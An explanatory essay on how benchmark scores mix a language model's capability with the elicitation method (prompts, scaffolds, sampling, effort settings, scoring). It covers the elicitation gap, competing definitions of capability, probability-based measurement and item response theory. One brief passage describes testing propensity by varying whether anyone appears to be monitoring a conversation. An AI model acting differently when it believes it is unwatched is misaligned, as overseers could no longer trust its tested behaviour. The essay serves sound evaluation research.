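# Separating an AI Model's Capability from the Method Used to Elicit It

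## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing firms run language models on benchmarks to find out what the models can do, and they usually report the result as one percentage. That percentage depends on the model and on how the testers worded the question, which tools they supplied, how long they let the model work and how strictly they marked the answers. Researchers call what a model can do under suitable conditions its capability, although they disagree about the exact definition. They call everything a tester does to get a trained model to show a capability elicitation.

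In June 2026, Anthropic published a typical pair of scores for its model Claude Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The model answered 59.0% of the questions correctly without tools and 64.5% when it could search the web and run code (*System Card*, 2026). Both runs used the same model, so the 5.5-point difference comes from the testing conditions.

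### From question to mark

A question from the exam goes first to the trained model, a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the facts that identify the model, such as its version, architecture and any fine-tuning, from the "operational context", which includes settings, tools and budget.

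A product name does not always identify the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safeguard triggered and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task, so Fable's score partly reflects Opus's performance.

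The tester writes a **prompt** around the question. It may fix the format of the answer, include a few solved examples, or ask for reasoning before the answer. Because every token depends on all the text before it, a change of wording shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. Wording can also mislead a model about the task. The original prompt for GraphWalks, a benchmark on which a model must trace paths through a huge network of nodes, could be read as asking for all nodes *up to* a given distance, but the answer key listed only those at *exactly* that distance. A model could therefore search the network perfectly and still lose marks. Anthropic rewrote the prompt for its own tests.

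The **scaffold**, also called a harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. When the model requests a web search, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue, until the model gives a final answer. For the 64.5% run, the tools were web search, page retrieval and code execution. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam's questions. It also had another model read the transcripts, so that any answer that came from such a source could be marked down. A looser blocklist would probably have raised the score by letting the model look up answers to the exam.

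Scaffolds can change scores a great deal. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, one copy of Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and a team of copies scored 93.3%. A much larger difference appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under a harness that treats all providers alike and 99.9% under OpenAI's own. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraph. If both runs used the same tasks, the harness accounts for the 37-point difference, which is larger than the usual gap between one generation of models and the next.

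Some scaffold effects are engineering faults. Anthropic replaced one Terminal-Bench harness because it timed out 2.7 times as often as the new one at one high effort setting. The old harness timed out more often because of how it waited for commands to finish. A timeout counts against the model even if it was close to a solution.

**Sampling settings** govern how the computer picks each token from the model's probabilities. The main one is temperature, T. If the model gives candidate token *i* a raw score z_i, the token's probability is

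p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If one candidate token's raw score is 2 higher than another's, it is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at temperature T = 1 and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5. At low temperatures the model gives nearly the same answer on every run, while at high temperatures its answers vary more. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens before one is drawn. Because the draw is random, a question the model gets right six times in ten earns either full marks or none on a single run. Anthropic kept the default settings and averaged five runs for most of its tests.

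A score also depends on the **inference budget**, the tokens, attempts or time that a model may spend on a task. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic capped Mythos 5 at one million tokens per question. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, had a cap of three million on the run with tools and used compaction, which replaces earlier working with a summary so that the model can continue. These details come from hugobowne's summary page, *Humanity’s Last Exam*. With tools, the older model scored 64.7% and Mythos 5 scored 64.5%. Without tools, they scored 56.8% and 59.0% respectively. The scores with tools might hide progress between the two models because the older one had three times the token limit.

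Many developers now offer the budget as a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works before it answers. More effort usually helps, but not always. The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.2, the November successor to Fable 5, on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. The scores and costs come from Aleinikov (2026), *Claude Fable 5.2*, except at High, where the score comes from Vonk (2026), *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, and the cost from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

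| Effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| High | 45.3% | $6.72 |
| Xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 |
| Max | 45.7% | $44.70 |

The most expensive setting did worse than the one below it. Anthropic saw something similar with Fable 5 on Vending-Bench, where the model did best at high effort, which is below the maximum. Effort settings also complicate comparisons between companies. Franzen points out that in the launch figures for FrontierCode, Fable ran at Xhigh and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at Medium. The eight-point gap between them therefore reflects differences in both model and effort. The testing firm Artificial Analysis addresses this by including the setting in the model's label. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback" and reports that it produced 275 million output tokens on the firm's tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million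 for comparable models.

The last component is the **scoring rule**, which turns an answer into a mark. For multiple-choice questions, a short program can search the answer for a letter. For open answers, testers often have a second model judge whether the response matches the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes both in its published method. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge model for Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. The choice of judge model can matter more than the choice of tools. On DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, changing the judge model shifts scores by 10 to 25 points but doesn't change how the systems rank.

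The scoring rule must also specify how to count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in an independent test and refused 9% of the questions. A refusal caused by a safeguard is weak evidence about what the model knows.

Requiring consistent answers has a similar effect. In *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt. When the researchers gave credit only if a model answered every variant correctly on every repeat, the same five averaged 85.8%. The first score measures typical performance, and the second measures reliability.

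Another technique, **fine-tuning**, changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Testers may use a small amount of fine-tuning to make a model follow an answer format or stop refusing tasks. Researchers often count this as elicitation, but the classification is less clear than with prompting, because the extra training may also teach the model something it could not do before.

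### The elicitation gap

These choices allow a definition. An elicitation setup, e, is one full specification of prompt, scaffold, sampling settings and budget. Let S(m, e) be the average score that model m would reach under e over many repeated runs, with the questions and the scoring rule held constant. Let C be a class of setups that a tester is willing to consider. The elicitation gap is then

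G(m, e; C) = max over e′ in C of S(m, e′) − S(m, e)

The gap is the best score that any setup in the class C would produce, minus the score under the setup in use, e. If e belongs to C, the gap cannot be negative.

The table above gives an example. If C consists of the three effort settings, with everything else fixed, and we treat the published scores as exact, the best setup is Xhigh, at 49.1%. The gap is 3.8 points for a tester who used High, 3.4 for one who used Max, and zero for one who used Xhigh.

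A gap of zero means only that no other method in C does better. Adding a new scaffold to C may make the gap at Xhigh positive again. Enlarging C can raise the gap or leave it unchanged but never shrink it, so a figure for the gap means little unless the tester states the class. The sensible class depends on whose use of the model the tester is assessing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, points out in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A lone amateur and a well-funded team therefore call for different classes, and the same model on the same test would have a different gap for each.

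Nobody can search the whole of a realistic class, if only because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. A tester tries a subset and takes the best result, which cannot exceed the best in the whole class. The measured gap is therefore a lower bound, and how far it falls short depends on what the tester missed. Someone who tried only High and Max on FrontierCode would have found a gap of 0.4 points at High and might have stopped there, although the setting between them gave a gap of 3.8 points.

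Sampling noise complicates this because testers observe only estimates of S. On a benchmark of 2,500 questions, the randomness of the model's answers contributes a standard error of at most one percentage point to a single run, so the 5.5-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam is very unlikely to be luck. The standard error can be larger on smaller benchmarks. With the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, it can reach four points on a single run and nearly two on an average of five. On a test of that size, the drop from Xhigh to Max would be, at best, weak evidence of a real difference.

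Noise also biases the estimate upward. A tester who tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick a prompt that was lucky as well as good, so the measured gap can exceed the true one. The usual remedy is to choose the setup on one set of questions and measure it on another.

### Why the difference matters

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to draw it out. When the ability is dangerous, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, these two explanations call for different responses and can lead to different decisions about releasing the model. According to AISI, research suggests that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A user who finds the right technique after release gets that improvement without any further training.

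*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., May 2022) tested text-davinci-002, a model in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI had already released, on MultiArith, a collection of school arithmetic problems that take several steps. With an ordinary prompt, the model solved 17.7% of them. The score rose to 78.7% when the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the final number. The model's weights were the same in both tests. A tester who had tried only the ordinary prompt could reasonably have reported that the model could not do multi-step arithmetic.

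## What it means for a model to have a capability

That report would have been true or false depending on what "could not" means. Anyone who thinks text-davinci-002 could do the arithmetic all along is making a claim about what it would have done in other conditions. That claim can be interpreted in at least three ways, which lead to the same conclusion about this model but to different conclusions in cases that testers now meet regularly.

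### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem in 1965, when Noam Chomsky separated a speaker's competence, their stable knowledge of the language, from performance, their use of it on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence has performed badly but hasn't forgotten any grammar.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) discusses an argument by the linguist Roni Katzir that the distinction does not carry over to models, because a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. As Hu and Levy read it, the model's next-token probabilities follow from its weights and the preceding text, and the computer works them out in full every time. Extra time therefore does nothing for the model, whereas a person who misreads a sentence may recover with more time. The argument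 holds for a single token but not for a whole answer, because a model that writes out its reasoning computes the final number from a longer text, as text-davinci-002 did on its better run.

The word "competence" does refer to something in a machine, but Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance doesn't provide a procedure for finding it. Psychologists know roughly how tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect people's performance, but there is no settled list of what interferes with a language model's performance.

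### Three definitions

It is too broad to say that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, because those conditions can include being given the answer. Suppose a tester instructs the model in the prompt to reply "41" to any question, then asks for 17 + 24. The model answers correctly, but the tester learns nothing about whether it can add. The tester could supply the answer to every sum this way and report a score of 100%.

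The conditional analysis comes from the philosophy of action and goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. It holds that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Philosophers have since adapted it to machine-learning models. In their version, a model M can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across questions, M succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that it aims at X. M refers only to the weights and architecture, so prompts, sampling settings and tools count as background conditions.

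Aiming at X stands in for trying to do X, and it doesn't require the model to have intentions. A tester can check for it by changing the question. If the model is adding, its output should change when 17 becomes 18 and stay the same when "What is 17 + 24?" becomes "What is the sum of 17 and 24?" The model with the dictated answer fails this check because it still replies 41 when 17 becomes 18. A model that gives 40 for the original sum, however the tester words it, and 41 for the altered one passes even though both answers are wrong, because it is aiming at addition but doing it badly.

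To apply the analysis, a tester asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check and measures the success rate among the rest. This matters when models refuse. If the refusals in the independent test of Claude Fable 5 counted as errors, the model's 53% on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to 58% of the questions it attempted. Its score if it attempted every question could differ from 58%, since the refused questions may be harder or easier than the others. The analysis also helps describe the effect of safety training, which mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks and has little effect on its chance of success when it does.

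The analysis has problems in extreme cases. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input changes the right answer, so the tester has no harmless rewording to use. It would also be odd to call a model capable of a task if safety training ensured that no prompt could get it to attempt the task, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, start from fragility instead. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. To measure this one, an engineer would vary the force and record how the chance of breakage changes. For an AI system the corresponding quantity is

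p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, π stands for the properties of the situation and θ for those of the system. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes.

A capability is a disposition whose probability varies with the parts of π that make the behaviour harder. In arithmetic, these demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. If the probability varies with parts of π that change the incentives, the disposition is a propensity. For example, to find out how readily a system gives disallowed advice, a tester might vary how urgent the user's need seems, whether the user offers a moral justification and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation.

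A capability in this sense is a curve, or a surface if there are several demands, and a single percentage can't replace it. Suppose one model solves 90% of two-step problems and 10% of eight-step ones, while another solves 50% of each. Both score 50% on a test with equal numbers of the two types, but the second model is five times as likely to solve an eight-step problem. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to dipping eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting its temperature as 62.5% because five of them reacted.

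This approach needs a theory of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's own failures, since otherwise the definition is circular. Voudouris and colleagues concede that AI research has no mature theory of this kind. More awkwardly, the approach has no obvious place for a prompt like "Let's think step by step", which doesn't change the number of steps or digits in a problem and is hard to see as an incentive. Voudouris and colleagues allow that thinking time, tools and the ambiguity of the prompt may be further dimensions of π, but a tester still has to choose settings for them when reporting the curve.

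The third definition settles which settings to use by taking the best ones available. It defines a capability, Cap(m; C), as the highest score that model m can reach with any setup in a stated class C. This score is the first term in the formula for the elicitation gap. The best-performance definition doesn't require a theory of difficulty or a notion of trying.

It does require the tester to decide two things. The first is whether to use one setup for the whole benchmark or allow a different one for each question. If a model answers only half of the questions correctly with one prompt and only the other half with another, it scores 50% with either prompt alone but 100% if the tester can pick the better prompt for each question. The second is what to leave out of C. If C includes prompts that state the answers, any model that can copy has every capability on the benchmark, which is the problem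 that led philosophers to bring in trying.

### Hard cases

Prompts range from a general nudge to a complete solution. "Let's think step by step" is the same sentence for every problem and mentions no arithmetic, so it can't have supplied the answers or the method. It revealed an ability that the model already had. If a prompt contains the answer, the model's success is no evidence that it can do arithmetic. A prompt that explains column addition digit by digit falls between these two. The model's answers then change with the numbers but not with the wording, so under the conditional analysis it can add. That conclusion seems premature, since the model may only be able to follow written instructions. The dispositional account handles this case better. Supplying the method makes the task less demanding, so success with the instructions and success without them belong at different points on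 the curve of performance against task demands, and the tester should report both.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, turns this into an experiment. The researchers mark which earlier steps each step of a task depends on. They then measure success on a step X with nothing supplied, with correct results for the earlier steps, and with false ones. They call the three success rates natural, intrinsic and resilience capability. In symbols,

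Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

where a is the state of the earlier steps and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. Suppose a model has to read values off a chart and add them. If it gets 30% of the totals right unaided and 90% right when the tester hands it the values, its trouble is mostly with reading charts. The comparison covers only the prerequisites that somebody thought to list.

A scaffold can also do the hard part of a task. A model with a code interpreter can multiply two twelve-digit numbers correctly, but the interpreter does the multiplication. Voudouris and colleagues would have the tester first specify which system the score describes. A fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile, but dropping the box tests the glass and the box together. Likewise, a model with tools and the same model without them are two systems with different capabilities.

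Under the conditional analysis, tools are background conditions, so the multiplication would seem to be a capability of the bare weights. But its proponents treat whatever stays fixed across all of a model's tests as part of the model, and they think that a sufficiently complex scaffold makes a new model. They regard the boundary as largely a convention. That seems right, although a reader who sees only the model's name beside a score can't tell which convention the tester chose. A simple check is to put a much weaker model into the same scaffold. If it does nearly as well, the scaffold probably accounts for most of the score.

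Learning from the prompt is harder to classify, because the model uses no outside program. Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt. It would be strange to say that the model could translate Kalamang beforehand, but it could already learn the language from such material. Under both the conditional analysis and the best-performance definition, the model counts as able to translate Kalamang as soon as the teaching material is among the allowed conditions. A tester who followed the dispositional account could instead measure the model's ability to learn by plotting its success against the amount of teaching material.

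Ordinary few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples, are harder to classify, because the examples may only show the model which task the tester wants, or they may teach it something. If the score stops rising after two or three examples, they probably just clarified the task, but if it keeps rising through hundreds, the model is probably learning from them. The distinction is even harder to make with fine-tuning, because whatever the model learns from the examples ends up in its weights.

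What a rare success shows about a model's capability depends on how likely it was to happen by guessing. A nonzero chance of success isn't enough, because a program that picks tokens at random has some chance of writing anything. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 tries. Random guessing would do just as well if the task were to find a four-digit PIN. But for a 100-token answer, a program picking at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular text about once in 10^500 tries. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries is doing something very different from guessing, even if many different answers would be acceptable.

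Under the conditional analysis, the model still lacks the ability because it is far from reliable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. A single success or failure is not enough to establish whether a model has a capability. A failure, for example, may be caused by unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in how the scoring program read the answer.

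On the dispositional account, a success rate of 0.0001 is a low point on the curve. Under the best-performance definition, whether the model has the capability depends on whether C allows 10,000 attempts and a way to identify the successful one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. (Researchers call this probability pass@k, here with k = 10,000.) A burglar trying keys can use those odds because the right key opens the door, but a doctor with 10,000 diagnoses, one of them correct, can't use them without a way to tell which one it is.

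Mathematics contests had already raised the question of whether to credit a result to the model alone or to the model together with the method used to run it. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. The article compares this to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best solution. The Olympiad's president said that the organisers could not validate the methods, including the amount of computing used.

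The same question arises on a much larger scale with OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the run used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. OpenAI credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system" and shortly afterward says it used "an internal model".

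The system clearly found the proof, given that much computing. What we can conclude about the model depends on how the agents worked. If they made 10,000 independent attempts with a proof checker at the end, this is the rare-success case again, and one agent could have found the proof with enough luck. If they split the problem into parts and built on one another's results, perhaps no single agent could have finished it in any realistic number of tries, just as no single employee of an aircraft company could build an airliner.

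The comparison with a company is imperfect because employees know different things, whereas copies of one model share the same weights. If the agents were such copies, any mathematics that didn't come from the prompts or tools must have come from those weights. It seems fairest to credit the system with the proof and the model with the mathematical skill that the system drew on. Still, proving one theorem doesn't show how reliably the same setup would solve other problems of that difficulty.

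### Whether any measurement is free of elicitation

A tester can also assess a language model without asking it to do anything, by reading its probabilities directly. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and the tester can compare the two numbers. Showing the model the same fragment and asking which word is likely to come next adds a second task, because the model must then answer a question about language as well as use it.

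In 2023 Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of probabilities on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, all weak by present standards. The tests covered predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less as the prompts and tasks moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure under prompting isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggested that if models have a competence distinct from performance, it is most naturally found in the probabilities.

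They tried only three types of prompt, none with solved examples. Their preferred method also needs access that companies can withdraw. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 newer models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on how emphasis affects meaning. If someone asks whom Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold.

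String probabilities (the probabilities of the whole sentences in context) favoured the better sentence more often than chance in every model, and did better than prompting in the smaller models. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, a forced-choice prompt, which shows both sentences and asks which is better, did much better than string probabilities. The 31-billion-parameter model reached 95.3% with one wording of the prompt and 91.7% with another. In the 12- and 26-billion-parameter models, only one of the two wordings did significantly better than string probabilities, so the advantage of prompting depended on the wording.

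Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom add such emphasis unless asked, so both sentences are unlikely as output and their probabilities are harder to compare. Forced choice only requires the model to read the emphasis. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more with string probabilities than with forced choice, and the number of cases in which forced choice was significantly better rose from five to twelve.

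String probabilities depend on what sort of text a model tends to write and on what comes before the string, so they don't measure the model's knowledge independently of elicitation. Pasternak's own probability test used a light elicitation setup. It put a standard system message before every item and, for two of the six kinds of sentence, began the reply with "Therefore," to encourage a deduction.

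Pasternak doubts that there has to be a single "true" indicator of a model's language abilities. Prompts may test something like comprehension and probabilities something like production, and a model can be better at one than the other. One reply is that the two aren't equally good evidence of ability. If models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to write them, their judgements may be more like knowing a bread recipe than being able to bake, and only the probabilities would show real command of the language.

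The main evidence for the reply is a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who looked for signs that models introspect when they judge sentences and found none. As Pasternak points out, that is a null result, so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are separate. The reply also works poorly outside grammar. The probability that text-davinci-002 gives to the right number immediately after an arithmetic problem is about as direct a measurement as possible, but it would probably miss much of the ability that appeared when the model wrote out its working.

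A capability could also be defined by the network's internals instead of its behaviour. Under this definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit for addition, meaning a part of the network that carries out that computation, even if nothing ever activates it. This definition doesn't mention test conditions, and researchers have found circuits for some specific abilities. But they usually find circuits by running the model on inputs they choose, and a circuit that no input could activate would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to release the model.

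## Why one score cannot separate capability from elicitation

On any of the behavioural definitions, a tester has to infer a capability from scores, and often has only one score. That score depends at least on what the model can do and on how much of that the setup draws out, and the tester knows neither in advance. Many combinations of the two would normally produce the same score, so the tester cannot determine either the capability or the quality of the elicitation from the score alone.

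A tester who chose the setup and can print every line of it may still not know how much it affects the score. For example, anyone who tested text-davinci-002 with the ordinary arithmetic prompt could have described that prompt exactly without knowing that a different one would more than quadruple the score.

Two unknowns is also a generous count. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer. A leaderboard fixes c and j, and its readers then treat the result as a property of m. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, go further and write the score on question i as

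φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

Here θ_i is the model's ability on the question and ε_i is random noise. The terms between them are systematic shifts caused by the phrasing x_i, the sampling settings h and the context c, such as a system prompt. The dots stand for anything else that shifts the score. With each extra term, more combinations of values give the same total.

Adding questions to a test doesn't separate capability from elicitation. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Charles Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. A score of 40% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of about five percentage points. With a million questions, the error falls to about 0.05 points, but the result is only a more precise estimate of the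 model's average under that one setup.

Manski starts from weak assumptions and accepts a range of answers. If we assume only that the setup belongs to the class C, a true average of 40% means the best score in C lies between 40% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires another measurement or a stronger assumption.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that a score is the product of a ceiling K, the score the model would reach if fully drawn out, and a fraction f that says how much of the ceiling the setup reaches:

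score = K × f, with f between 0 and 1

Suppose a model's score is the highest score it could reach, its ceiling, multiplied by the fraction of that ceiling the method elicits. A score of 40% could then come from a model with a ceiling of 80% and a method that elicits half of it, or from a model with a ceiling of 40% and a method that elicits all of it. Any other ceiling from 40% to 100% is also possible, with a different fraction elicited.

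A second score can help. If another prompt raises the result from 40% to 60%, the ceiling must be at least 0.6, so the tester can rule out that the first prompt elicited everything the model could do. If the second prompt also gives 40%, the tester learns much less, because both prompts may elicit the same half of the model's capability. To find the ceiling exactly, the tester has to know f for at least one setup.

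Now suppose instead that ability and setup add up on the logit scale, which measures a probability p by the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). Taking all the questions to be equally hard, we can write

score = σ(θ + u), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

with θ for the model's ability and u for the quality of the setup. A model of ability 2 in a poor setup of quality −2 scores σ(0), or 50%. So does a model of ability 0 in a setup of quality 0. Improve the setup by one unit and both score σ(1), or 73%. Improve it by another and both score 88%. The two pairs always move together, because adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from every u leaves every prediction unchanged. Testing the same model under a hundred setups would not break the tie.

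Those tests would still be useful because they measure differences between setups. The rise from 50% to 73% shows that the second setup is one unit better than the first, whatever the ability. Calculating the elicitation gap from a given score requires only this difference. If the best setup in C is one unit better than the one in use, the gap at a score of 50% is 23 points for either pair.

To measure absolute ability, the tester needs an anchor. One option is to define the bare question, with no tools or examples, as quality 0. The tester can then run the model on the bare question. A score of 88% would indicate an ability of 2, and a score of 50% would indicate an ability of 0. With this anchor, "ability" means performance on the bare question, and a different anchor would give the same model a different ability.

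The additive formula also has no built-in maximum, because any model scores close to 100% with a large enough u. A maximum exists only once the tester limits the class of setups.

The two formulas lead to different conclusions from the same real scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Under the multiplicative formula, the model's ceiling is at least 55.4%, and the standardised scaffold reaches at most 83% of it. Under the additive formula, Claude Code is 0.38 units better than the standardised scaffold, but the scores don't determine the model's absolute ability.

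The two formulas also predict different scores for other models, if each scaffold has the same effect on all of them. A model that scored 90% with the standardised scaffold would reach 93% with Claude Code under the additive formula and 109% under the multiplicative one. Since a score can't exceed 100%, one such model would rule out the multiplicative formula. More data can therefore test some of the assumptions, although a single score can't test any.

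### Item response theory

A benchmark score is an average over many answers, so it is tempting to think that the tester has hundreds of equations after all. The trouble is that each question brings an unknown of its own, its difficulty. Item response theory (IRT) is the standard way of handling this. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it lets them compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, test-taker i answers question j correctly with probability

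P = σ(θ_i − β_j)

where θ_i is ability and β_j is difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of getting it right. Given the answers of many test-takers to overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together.

The additive tie reappears here in another form, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The statistician therefore has to choose the zero point arbitrarily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a version of this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gave each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The slopes created a second tie, because multiplying them by a constant and dividing the capabilities and difficulties by the same constant also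 changes no prediction. The paper broke both ties by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 is therefore its distance above WinoGrande's difficulty, in units set by WinoGrande's slope.

The research group Epoch AI now runs an index on the same principle. According to its *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

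Neither version has a term for the elicitation setup. Ho and colleagues took part of their data from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model on a benchmark. Any help a model got from its scaffold must therefore show up as capability or noise. On Epoch's figures, a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and one at 150 should score 72%. If a better scaffold produced that rise, it would look like a ten-point gain in capability, judged by this benchmark alone. That is half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this effect, unless the model had the better scaffold on most of them.

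The obvious repair is to add the missing term. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do this for coding agents. The probability that model m with scaffold s solves task j becomes

P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j)

This is the additive formula from above with task difficulty added back, and it has the same weakness. Two of the four benchmarks ran every model with the same scaffold. With only that kind of data, making the scaffold one unit better and the tasks one unit harder would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. The scaffold's contribution can be estimated only from data in which scaffolds vary, and the formula assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model.

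Voudouris and colleagues, who define a capability as a disposition, object to most uses of IRT in AI for a more basic reason. When the only input is a table of successes and failures, high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and high ability means only that the system passed items that others failed. Using difficulty and ability to explain those same results is therefore circular. Two items can have the same difficulty but require different skills, and the fitted numbers can't be used to write a new item of a chosen difficulty. The estimates also depend on which systems were in the sample, although a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were tested.

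The point about circularity seems right, but the one about the sample needs a qualification. If the Rasch model held exactly, changing the sample would move the zero point, but the differences between abilities would stay the same apart from noise. The dependence on the sample becomes serious when the Rasch model fits badly, for instance because some AI models are good at code and poor at images. Voudouris and colleagues don't reject IRT itself. They point to research on working memory, where a theory predicts which tasks will be harder before anyone takes the test.

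### A single agent's profile

A study of workplace tasks tries to supply difficulty from outside in this way. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, had two language models apply written rubrics to 19,535 benchmark items. The rubrics rate how heavily an item draws on capabilities such as memory, language and planning, on a scale from 0 to 5. In a simplified version with one capability, the log-odds of success are

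α + c − λD

where c is the agent's capability, D the item's demand, λ the slope (how much each extra level of demand hurts) and α an intercept that applies to every item alike. The full version combines eight capabilities.

Even with so many items and difficulty rated in advance, different combinations of capability and slope can fit one agent's answers equally well. At a demand of 3, a capability of 4 with a slope of 1 gives the same result as a capability of 7 with a slope of 2. Items spread over many levels of demand could help distinguish capability from slope, but 97% of the items in this collection have a language demand of level 1 or 2. Prunty and colleagues treat slope and capability as inseparable for a single agent and fix the slope at 1.

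The intercept α matters more for elicitation, because if a prompt handicaps an agent equally on every item, the handicap belongs there. But raising all of an agent's capabilities by one and lowering α by one changes no prediction, so a capable agent with a bad prompt looks just like a weaker agent with a good one. The answers still show which capabilities are strong or weak relative to the agent's own average.

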